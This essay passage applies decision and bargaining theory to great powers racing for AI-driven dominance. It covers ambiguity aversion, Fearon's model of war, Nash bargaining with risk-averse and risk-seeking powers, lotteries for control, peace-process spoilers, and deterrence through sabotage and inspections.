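A settlement also has unknown odds, because nobody can be sure that a rival will honour it. In Moorhouse's example of two great powers, using base-10 logarithms, winning is worth 4, losing is worth 0 and a half share is worth 3.7. Suppose one power thinks its chance of winning is between 0.2 and 0.8. The table compares the race with two settlements, one with a rival whose past conduct is fairly well known and one with a rival that might be almost certain to cheat. As before, a power that is cheated gets the losing outcome.

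| Option | Plausible chance of success | Lowest value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Settle with the better-known rival | 0.6 to 0.95 | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| Settle with the less-known rival | 0.1 to 0.95 | 0.37 | 3.5 |

Under the maxmin rule, the power should settle with the better-known rival, because 2.2 is more than 0.8, and race against the less-known one, because 0.37 is less than 0.8. Ambiguity therefore counts against whichever option the party understands less well, which could easily be the settlement if it is a kind of treaty nobody has tried before.

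In general, a party that follows the rule should race only if its lowest plausible chance of winning is above p* times the lowest plausible chance that the deal holds. Here p* is 0.925, so the power should settle if the lowest plausible chance that its rival will keep the agreement is at least about 0.22. Inspections could raise that lowest chance enough by ruling out the worst possibilities, even if the power's best estimate stayed the same.

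### How ambiguity affects bargaining

Ambiguity about who will win can widen the bargaining range, because each party judges the race by its own worst case. Suppose two risk-neutral powers agree that the first has a chance of winning between 0.2 and 0.8. The first judges the race as if its chance were 0.2, and so does the second, whose chance is 0.2 if the first's is 0.8. Each would accept a fifth of the total, which leaves three-fifths as surplus. If both had known that the odds were even, there would have been no surplus. When risk-neutral parties share one range of estimates, the surplus as a fraction of the total equals the width of that range.

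With logarithmic utility, the effect is much smaller. Under ambiguity, each of Moorhouse's powers would accept about 6 units instead of 100, but the surplus was already 98% of the 10,000 units without it.

Ambiguity can also offset some overconfidence. If two risk-neutral rivals each put their own chance of winning between 0.4 and 0.9, their midpoints add up to 1.3. They can still agree on a division if each judges by its lowest estimate, because those add up to only 0.8. If each is confident enough to narrow the range to between 0.55 and 0.75, the midpoints stay the same, but the lowest estimates add up to 1.1 and no division satisfies both.

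Doubts about whether the other side will honour a deal shrink the range of acceptable settlements again. Suppose the two risk-neutral powers, each with a worst-case chance of winning of 0.2, also think the chance that the other honours a settlement could be as low as 0.6. Each then needs a third of the total instead of a fifth. If that chance could be as low as 0.4, each needs half, and if it could be any lower, they cannot settle.

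Experiments on legal disputes support the view that ambiguity affects bargaining. In *Ambiguity and liability negotiations* (1993), a study of simulated medical cases, people who played plaintiffs and defendants changed their settlement offers according to how ambiguous their chance of winning at trial was. *Settling liability disputes* (1994) reports that the number of settlements differed by up to 69% depending on which side faced more ambiguity. The side that faced less generally had the advantage, as the maxmin rule predicts. If one risk-neutral power is sure its chance of winning is 0.5, while its rival can only place its own chance between 0.2 and 0.8, the smallest shares they would accept are 50% and 20% of the total. Splitting the remaining 30% equally would give them 65% and 35%.

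A weak party may therefore gain by keeping a stronger one uncertain. *Peace in the Face of Uncertainty* (2024) models a government that divides resources with rebels whose only leverage is the threat of violence, and finds that greater uncertainty can benefit the rebels even if no war breaks out. But once the government is willing to risk war, more uncertainty makes war more likely.

### Uncertainty in models of war

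Most formal models of war assume that states know the relevant probabilities, so they deal with risk rather than ambiguity. They can still help show when ignorance is dangerous. *Learning When to Fight* (Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa, 2026) models a state that can pay to learn its own strength in secret before its rival makes an offer. If learning is too expensive, neither side knows more than the other, and they stay at peace. War is most likely when learning is moderately costly, because the rival can't tell whether the state has learned anything and may misjudge its offer.

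Gibilisco and colleagues find that greater uncertainty mostly leads to more war. The exception arises only when uncertainty is great and mainly concerns a state's own costs of fighting rather than relative strength. They cite Tchaouchev's research on fifteenth-century gunpowder artillery, which found that early doubts about how well cannons worked fuelled conflict, and that battlefield demonstrations later reduced it by bringing rulers' beliefs into line.

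Muhammet Bas and Robert Schub found a more hopeful result in 2016. They measured how hard it was to predict a war's outcome from the distribution of power among all the states that might join in. According to Chicago Policy Review's *When Does War Transpire?* (2017), raising this uncertainty from the 10th to the 90th percentile lowered the probability of conflict from 15.6% to 9.7%. In a separate model of the number of conflicts each year, the expected number fell from about 11 to less than 1. The large difference between these results suggests that the size of the effect depends heavily on the method.

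Chicago Policy Review attributes the result to ambiguity aversion, but states that know the odds and dislike risk could behave the same way. A single decision rarely shows which explanation is right. The power that settled with the better-known rival acted just like one that was certain its chance of winning was 0.2 and the chance of an honest rival was 0.6. *Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty* (2022) explains that if no single set of probabilities fits a choice, some random mixture of the available options must be better. Historians seldom know enough about a government's options to apply that test.

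The forum post *Ambiguity causes conflict* argues that vague commitments start wars. Before the First World War, Britain kept its relationship with France deliberately unclear. French leaders expected British help, while German leaders thought Britain would probably stay out. The post's examples are informal and chosen to illustrate its argument. They also concern a different problem, since each side made a fairly confident forecast despite the ambiguity. If both had taken their worst plausible odds seriously, the ambiguity would have made them more cautious.

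### Rawls, Harsanyi and the worst case

Philosophers and economists had argued about worst-case reasoning before Gilboa and Schmeidler devised their rule. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls claimed that people behind the veil of ignorance would use maximin, choosing the option whose worst outcome is best. He thought maximin suited situations in which people have no sound basis for estimating probabilities, care little about gaining more than the minimum they can secure, and could face intolerable outcomes under the other options.

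The economist John Harsanyi replied in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975) with the example of a New Yorker who must choose between a tedious, badly paid job at home and an excellent one in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job means flying there, and the plane might crash. Maximin therefore requires the New Yorker to take the bad job, however small the chance of a crash. Harsanyi thought people who didn't know their place in society should assume an equal chance of being anyone, and choose the society with the highest average utility.

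Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule avoids the absurd result because the traveller can rule out a large probability of a crash. The rule becomes as extreme as maximin only when a person can't rule out any probability. For the two powers, maximin doesn't favour either option, since losing the race and being cheated are equally bad.

Rawls's second condition resembles the argument from abundance, because a party that cares little about gaining more than a secure minimum has steeply diminishing marginal utility. But expected utility already accounts for this, so a follower of Harsanyi can accept the condition and still reject maximin. It is harder to settle whether ignorance justifies equal probabilities, because those probabilities depend on how the outcomes are divided. A power with three rivals could give itself a 50% chance of winning, because it will either win or not, or a 25% chance, because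 any of the four might win.

### Objections and less extreme rules

Under the maxmin rule, strong evidence about what is likely may not affect the choice. Suppose the power's best estimates are that it has a 50% chance of winning and that the less-known rival has a 90% chance of keeping its word. Settling is then worth about 3.3 and racing 2. But if the power can't rule out that the rival's chance of keeping its word is as low as 10%, or that its own chance of winning is as low as 20%, it should still race under the rule.

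The choice also depends on which probabilities the power includes in the set. If the lowest plausible chance of an honest rival is 0.25, it should settle, and if it is 0.2, it should race. An adviser could therefore change national policy by persuading colleagues to include one slightly more pessimistic scenario.

People who follow the rule can also make plans that they later abandon. Another of Ellsberg's urns holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. A person wins if the ball drawn is yellow, and can choose either red or black as a second winning colour. Black is the cautious choice, because black and yellow together have a known chance of two-thirds, while red and yellow might have only one-third. But if the person then learns that the ball isn't yellow, they want to switch to red, because red now has at least a one-third chance and black might have none.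 A government could likewise sign a settlement and later want to leave it because of news that it had already allowed for when it signed.

Ellsberg proposed a milder rule, which gives weight ρ to an option's value on the best estimates and 1 − ρ to its value in the worst case. In the example of the less-known rival, racing is worth 0.8 + 1.2ρ and settling is worth about 0.37 + 2.96ρ, so the power should settle if ρ is more than about a quarter.

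Other rules assign probabilities to the possible odds, but treat uncertainty about them with extra caution. Suppose a risk-neutral party thinks its chance of winning is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8. If it averages the square roots of these two values and squares the result, it will accept a guaranteed share as low as 45%. The minimum would be 20% under maxmin and 50% if the party simply averaged the odds.

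The economist Truman Bewley's rule is more demanding. As *Objective and Subjective Rationality* explains, a person who follows it prefers one option to another only if it is better under every plausible probability. The power could prefer settling only if it was sure that its rival had at least an 87% chance of keeping the deal. Otherwise it would have no preference, and might keep doing whatever it was already doing, which could be racing.

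All these rules assume that people either dislike ambiguity or are neutral towards it. *Contests with Ambiguous Prizes* (Deck, Hathaway and colleagues, 2025) found that people in laboratory contests invested significantly less when the prize was ambiguous than when they knew the odds of its possible values. But ambiguity can also encourage contestants. *Contests with ambiguity* (Kelsey and Melkonyan, 2018) shows that when contestants are unsure what their opponents will do, the effect on their behaviour depends on whether pessimism or optimism is stronger.

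An optimist could give more weight to the best plausible odds than to the worst, like the people who preferred Ellsberg's unknown urn. Suppose two risk-neutral powers each have a chance of winning between 0.2 and 0.8, and each gives the higher figure a weight of 60% and the lower one 40%. Both will value the race as highly as a guaranteed 56% of the total. No split can give both that much, so they could not settle, even though they agree about what is known.

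## One party that prefers the gamble

A settlement is often possible even when one state values every further unit as much as the last, or likes to gamble. It depends on what all the parties would accept, and cautious parties would accept guaranteed shares so small that enough is often left to satisfy the demanding state.

### Why even risk-neutral rivals can settle

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states fight when fighting destroys things they could have kept. In his example, two people can agree on how to divide $100 or fight over it. Fighting costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. It is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20, or $30, to a risk-neutral person, so both prefer any division that gives each of them more than $30.

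More generally, suppose state A has a probability p of winning, and that A and B would lose fractions c_A and c_B of the prize by fighting. A will accept any share above p − c_A, and B will let A have any share below p + c_B. The bargaining range is therefore c_A + c_B wide, whichever side is more likely to win. If two powers with linear utility have a 60% and a 40% chance of winning a race that would destroy 5% of the total, they will demand at least 57% and 38%, which leaves 5% to divide.

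Fearon measures the costs of war relative to the value of winning. A state with little to gain from victory therefore has high costs in his model, even if war would hardly damage it. Abundance raises these relative costs for a party whose wants are nearly satisfied. It does not raise them for a party with linear utility, perhaps one whose moral view values resources in proportion to their amount. The range of settlements that party prefers to fighting therefore depends on how much fighting would destroy.

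His result assumes that states recognise a single true probability of victory, that they can divide what they are fighting over, and that neither is risk-seeking. He compares a risk-seeking leader to a compulsive gambler, who would keep accepting bets until he lost his state and regime. He doubts that many leaders have been like this, though he names Hitler as a possible exception. But the comparison assumes repeated bets. A leader who stakes everything on five even bets has only a 3% chance of surviving them all, while a race for a decisive strategic advantage might require only one win.

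### The price of a linear rival

In Moorhouse's example of two great powers, a power with logarithmic utility and an even chance of winning would accept as little as 100 of the 10,000 units instead of fighting. A power with linear utility would need about 5,000, the average of 10,000 and 1. Together they need about 5,100, so a settlement is possible, but the break-even calculation doesn't determine who gets the other 4,900.

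In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for choosing one division. As Volij and Winter (2002) explain in *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes*, Nash required the division to waste nothing and to treat two identical bargainers identically. It also had to stay the same if the bargainers rescaled their utilities or discarded options they would not have chosen. Only one rule satisfies all of these conditions, and it selects the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over what they would get without a deal. If the logarithmic power receives y units, this product is

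[(10,000 − y) − 5,000.5] × [ln y − ln 100].

It is largest when y is about 1,380, so the power with logarithmic utility gets about 14% and the power with linear utility gets about 86%. Two powers with logarithmic utility would each get half.

Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved in 1981 that, under Nash's rule, making a bargainer more risk-averse always helps the opponent. A power with a curvature of 2 would accept as little as 2 units instead of racing against the linear power, and Nash's rule would give it only about 100 units. So the diminishing returns that make a settlement easy to reach can also make it very unequal.

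Rausser and Simon (2016), in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, show that this weakness depends on a party's attitude to the risk of ending up with no deal or something nearly as bad, not on its attitude to gambles between good outcomes. Suppose a nation would be fully satisfied with 4,000 of the 10,000 units but has no use for fewer, so it would rather race than accept 3,000. If the parties can agree only on a fixed division, Nash's rule gives it 4,000 against a linear rival, nearly three times what the logarithmic power gets.

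Caution can also come from how a party weighs probabilities, as in Buchak's theory. Volij and Winter study a similar theory and find that when two cautious bargainers are certain to get nothing without a deal, further caution doesn't change their shares. Caution would matter in a race, where having no deal means taking a gamble. A party that values resources linearly but squares its chance of winning would value an even race at a quarter of the total, and Nash's rule would give it 37.5% against a risk-neutral rival.

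### Pretending to be risk-neutral

A cautious power would do much better if its rival thought it was risk-neutral. Suppose a race would destroy a tenth of the winner's prize and the rival has linear utility. Under Nash's rule, the cautious power gets about 1,470 units if the rival knows its utility is logarithmic, and 5,000 if the rival thinks it is linear.

*Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility* (Gómez, 2003) describes earlier work on bargainers who can lie about their utility but cannot claim to like risk. Each does best by claiming to be as close to risk-neutral as possible, whatever the other claims. When they divide a single good, both claim linear utility and each gets half.

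If the parties can also claim to like risk, the outcome is much less predictable. In Gómez's model, a coin toss decides who gets everything when the claims are too aggressive to allow an ordinary bargain. In his example, one party's utility is linear and the other's is the square root of its share. If both are honest, the cautious party gets a third. If both can claim anything, the cautious party could get any share from a quarter to a half, and whichever party commits first has the advantage.

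Pretence is dangerous in Moorhouse's original example, where a race destroys nothing. If two powers each insist on 5,000.5 units, they want one more unit between them than there is. If neither backs down, they will race, which is worth only 100 units to a power with logarithmic utility that could have had 1,380 by being honest. Fearon considers this problem a main cause of war between rational states. Each side knows its own strength and willingness to fight better than its rival does, and has a reason to exaggerate them.

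However, a bold party may sometimes gain by pretending to be cautious. In *The role of risk aversion in a simple bargaining model*, Osborne studies a standoff in which two sides each demand more than half and lose output until one concedes. In equilibrium, each side must be just likely enough to concede soon that the other is willing to wait. A more cautious side will wait only if the other is more likely to concede early, so caution can bring concessions sooner.

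A more risk-averse party needs better terms to accept a settlement that could leave it worse off than no deal, as Roth and Rothblum (1982) point out in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*. Suppose a power can safely keep its present 10 units, and a settlement has a one-in-five chance of collapsing and leaving it with 1. A power with linear utility would sign for about 12 units and one with logarithmic utility for about 18, but no amount would persuade a power with a curvature of 2. The same caution would make that power easy to satisfy if its alternative to settling were a race.

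### A party that likes risk

Suppose one power has convex utility, U(c) = c², so half of the total is worth only a quarter as much to it as the whole. This power, the expansionist, refuses a half share whenever its chance of winning is above about 25%. At even odds, it demands at least 71% of the total.

The table shows what different pairs of powers would accept at even odds in Moorhouse's example, and how Nash's rule would divide the total.

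| Pair | Least they accept together | Division under Nash's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Two logarithmic powers | 200 | 50% each |
| Logarithmic and linear | 5,100 | 14% and 86% |
| Logarithmic and expansionist | 7,171 | 9% and 91% |
| Two linear powers | 10,001 | No deal unless a race is costly |
| Linear and expansionist | 12,072 | No deal unless a race is costly |
| Two expansionists | 14,142 | No deal unless a race is costly |

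An expansionist power that likes gambling can therefore still reach a settlement with a cautious one. Even if the expansionist has a 90% chance of winning, the two need only about 9,490 units between them to settle. A settlement fails when both sides are demanding.

The prospect of destruction can make a deal possible between demanding powers. Almost any damage from a race is enough for two linear powers, but two expansionists would accept half each only if a race would destroy at least 29% of the winner's prize or carry at least a 50% risk of a disaster that left both with nothing.

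The expansionist may also not stay satisfied. With 7,071 units, it would still gamble for the rest if its chance of winning rose above 50%, whereas a power with logarithmic utility and 5,000 units would do so only above 92.5%. If a larger share gives the expansionist more military or computing power, a concession that prevents a race today could make one more likely later.

### Drawing lots for control

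Two expansionists would both prefer a coin toss for everything to an equal division, because an even chance of 10,000 units is worth twice as much to them as a certain 5,000. Volij and Winter note that Nash's rule also selects this coin toss for two risk-loving bargainers, however much they like risk. A lottery would give each the same chance of total control as a race between equals, without the destruction. If the powers were unequal, they could weight the lottery to match their chances of winning the race.

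Lotteries have sometimes replaced violence. Fearon mentions Mafia families that drew lots for construction contracts to avoid wars. He also suggests that rivals could take turns holding a prize they cannot divide, but he doubts that anyone proposed alternating kings in the dispute over the Spanish throne that led to the Franco-Prussian War. Such an arrangement would have broken too many conventions to work at home. A lottery for control of the world would probably meet more resistance, especially from citizens with logarithmic utility, who would value their country's even chance of everything no more than a guaranteed 100 units.

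The loser would also have to honour the result. In the comments on *All About Concave and Convex Agents*, one reader describes expansionists settling matters with a weighted coin toss, and another objects that the loser would have no reason to honour the result after the toss. If the losing power can still race at even odds, it will accept the draw only if its consolation prize is worth at least as much to it as racing. A logarithmic power would need 100 units, and an expansionist would need 71% of everything. The lottery is therefore easiest to enforce between parties that would rather have a fixed division. Two expansionists would have to give up their means of racing before the draw for the result to hold.

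They could make the draw less frightening by holding a hundred lotteries for 1% of the total each. But each power would then almost certainly end up with about half. On a scale where total control is worth 1, an expansionist would value this at about 0.25, compared with 0.5 for a single draw.

### More than two parties

If four powers each have a 25% chance of winning, one with logarithmic utility will settle for 10 units, one with linear utility for about 2,500, and an expansionist for 5,000. Three logarithmic powers can therefore settle with one expansionist and have nearly half the total left to divide. If two of the four are expansionists, they need the entire total between them. That leaves nothing for the other two, so the four cannot settle unless a race would itself cause losses.

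The other three could instead combine against a single expansionist. If they kept their joint 75% chance of winning and agreed to split the winnings equally, each would value the race as much as a guaranteed 440 units, up from 10. Paying the expansionist its 5,000 would still be better for them, provided it keeps its word, because each would be left with 1,667.

They would be in a much weaker position if they stopped racing. If this raised the expansionist's chance of winning to 90%, the expansionist would accept no less than 95% of the total. An agreement that restrains only its members can therefore increase the share needed to satisfy the outsider.

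### When nobody knows who the expansionist is

The powers may not know one another's preferences. Suppose a logarithmic power can make one offer to a rival at even odds, and the rival is either another logarithmic power or an expansionist. The table shows how much each of three offers is worth to the power making it, on a scale where a race is worth 2 and total control is worth 4.

| Units offered to the rival | If the rival is logarithmic | If the rival is an expansionist |
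|---|---|---|
| Just over 100 | 4.00 | 2.00 (race) |
| 5,000 | 3.70 | 2.00 (race) |
| Just over 7,071 | 3.47 | 3.47 |

The lowest offer is best if the chance that the rival is an expansionist is below about 27%. If that chance is 20%, the power should offer little more than 100 units and accept a one-in-five chance of a race, even though either kind of rival would accept a larger offer. Above 27%, it should offer 71% of the total, which is enough for an expansionist, even though a logarithmic rival would have settled for 100 units. If the power thinks it would be wrong or provocative to offer less than half, it should switch to the high offer when the chance is above 14%.

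A dangerous race makes the high offer more attractive. If racing carries a 15% risk of a disaster that would leave each side with 1 unit, the smallest share the expansionist would accept falls to 65%, and the power should offer that share once the chance of facing an expansionist is above about 20%.

Offering the rival a choice of deals could reveal its type. If it can have either a guaranteed 5,000 units or an even draw for everything, a logarithmic rival will take the 5,000 and an expansionist will take the draw. The logarithmic rival gains nothing by pretending to be an expansionist, because it values the draw at only 100 units. However, this works only if both sides would honour the draw.

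An expansionist could also sign an ordinary settlement and break it later. By the earlier trust calculation, a power with logarithmic utility and even odds of winning should sign an even split if it is at least 54% confident in its rival. If only expansionists cheat, it can tolerate up to a 46% chance of facing one. In a group of four, if each of the other three has an independent 10% chance of being an expansionist, there is a 27% chance that at least one will cheat. Even if a single cheat would leave the power with 1 unit, it would need a 62% chance of winning for racing to match signing for a quarter share, and its chance is only 25%. Moderate suspicion alone is therefore a weak reason for a cautious power to race.

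### Spoilers in peace processes

Mediators in civil wars have faced a similar problem. In *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes* (1997), the political scientist Stephen Stedman divided the leaders and factions that used violence to undermine peace agreements into three types. Limited spoilers wanted something specific, such as recognition or basic security. Greedy spoilers raised or lowered their demands depending on the costs and risks. Total spoilers wanted complete power and would not compromise. These types correspond only loosely to utility functions, but a limited spoiler resembles a party that needs a minimum share, a greedy one resembles the linear power, whose demands depend on its odds, and a total one resembles an extreme expansionist.

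In Mozambique, mediators offered the RENAMO rebels money and help in becoming a political party, and the rebels gave up the war. In Angola, the UNITA rebels signed an agreement in 1991 but returned to war after losing an election the following year, despite international efforts to conciliate them. The Khmer Rouge, which Stedman considered a total spoiler, signed Cambodia's peace agreement but then refused to disarm, and the United Nations held the 1993 election without it. Stedman called this the "departing train" strategy, in which the peace process goes ahead whether or not the spoiler joins. In Rwanda, extremists who opposed a power-sharing agreement organised the 1994 genocide, and the small international force there did not stop them.

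Stedman concluded that the right response depends on the type of spoiler. Concessions can satisfy a limited spoiler, but they may encourage a greedy one to ask for more and give a total one time and resources. It is hard to recognise the type early enough, because a total spoiler may sign an agreement for tactical reasons. Stedman classified these factions with hindsight, which mediators didn't have. He also studied few cases, and outside powers had far more leverage over these factions than anyone would have over a great power.

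### Buying off, excluding and deterring an expansionist

Paying an expansionist a fixed share rewards other parties for pretending to be one. A trade like Annie and Bob's, in which the bolder party takes less if growth disappoints and more if it is very large, could require the others to give up less. A story in *All About Concave and Convex Agents* extends this to a party that likes risk. Two friends are equally likely to have 10 gold each or 40 each. Suppose the ambitious one, who values wealth by its square, gives the modest one 5 gold if they are poor and gets 5 back if they are rich. If the modest friend has logarithmic utility, his certainty equivalent rises from 20 to about 23, and the ambitious one's rises from about 29 to 32. In a deal between powers, the modest side would need to be sure it could defend what remained.

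Excluding the expansionist works best when it has little chance of winning alone. Suppose three other powers with logarithmic utility would share everything equally if the expansionist failed, and end with 1 unit each if it succeeded. If its chance of success is 10%, the expansionist would need 32% of the total to give up the gamble, and the three should still agree to that share. They should exclude it only if its chance is below about 2%. The Khmer Rouge couldn't stop the Cambodian election, but an excluded AI power might need only one secret success to become dominant.

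Deterrence could make that success less likely. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states would sabotage any rival's AI project that seemed close to giving it dominance. They could begin with cyberattacks and, if necessary, bomb data centres. If an expansionist had an even chance of winning without sabotage, its rivals would need at least a 50% chance of stopping it to make it accept a guaranteed half. If it had a 90% chance, they would need a 72% chance of stopping it, compared with 44% for a linear power with the same odds.

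Harsher punishment is much less useful than reliable sabotage. Threatening to leave a defeated rival with 1 unit instead of 1,000 raises a logarithmic power's break-even probability for a half share from 0.70 to 0.92. It raises an expansionist's only from 0.24 to 0.25, because the expansionist cares little whether it is left with 1,000 units or 1.

Sabotage also has to keep working. If each attempt at dominance has an 80% chance of failing but failure only delays the expansionist, it has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. Its rivals would have to detect each project, which Forethought warns could be difficult if a state can build the key technologies in secret. They might also mistake a harmless project for a bid for dominance, and bombing a nuclear power's data centres could start the war they hoped to prevent. Forethought suggests that both sides might benefit if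 each let the other keep the ability to disable its systems, much as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences so that neither superpower could attack without fear of retaliation.

Rivals could also lower an expansionist's chance of winning by restricting its access to advanced chips or protecting their own AI models from theft. The table shows how this would lower the smallest guaranteed share the expansionist would accept instead of gambling, compared with the share other powers would accept.

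| Chance of winning | Logarithmic power's price | Linear power's price | Expansionist's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 50% | 71% |
| 25% | 0.1% | 25% | 50% |
| 10% | 0.03% | 10% | 32% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 1% | 10% |

If the expansionist's chance of winning is halved, the smallest guaranteed share it would accept instead of gambling falls by less than a third. Restrictions can also provoke the race they are meant to prevent if the expansionist decides to act while it still can, as Japan did in 1941. A power that wants only security might see the same restrictions as evidence that its rivals are the expansionists.

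Inspections that apply to everyone avoid singling out a suspect. With a half share, a power with logarithmic utility will keep an agreement unless its chance of successfully breaking it exceeds about 92%. The threshold is about 50% for a power with linear utility and about 25% for an expansionist. An agreement that keeps every member's chance below 25% would restrain all three, without anyone having to know which was which. The limit would have to be lower for a party with more convex utility, and no inspection regime could restrain one that preferred any chance of total control to a share.
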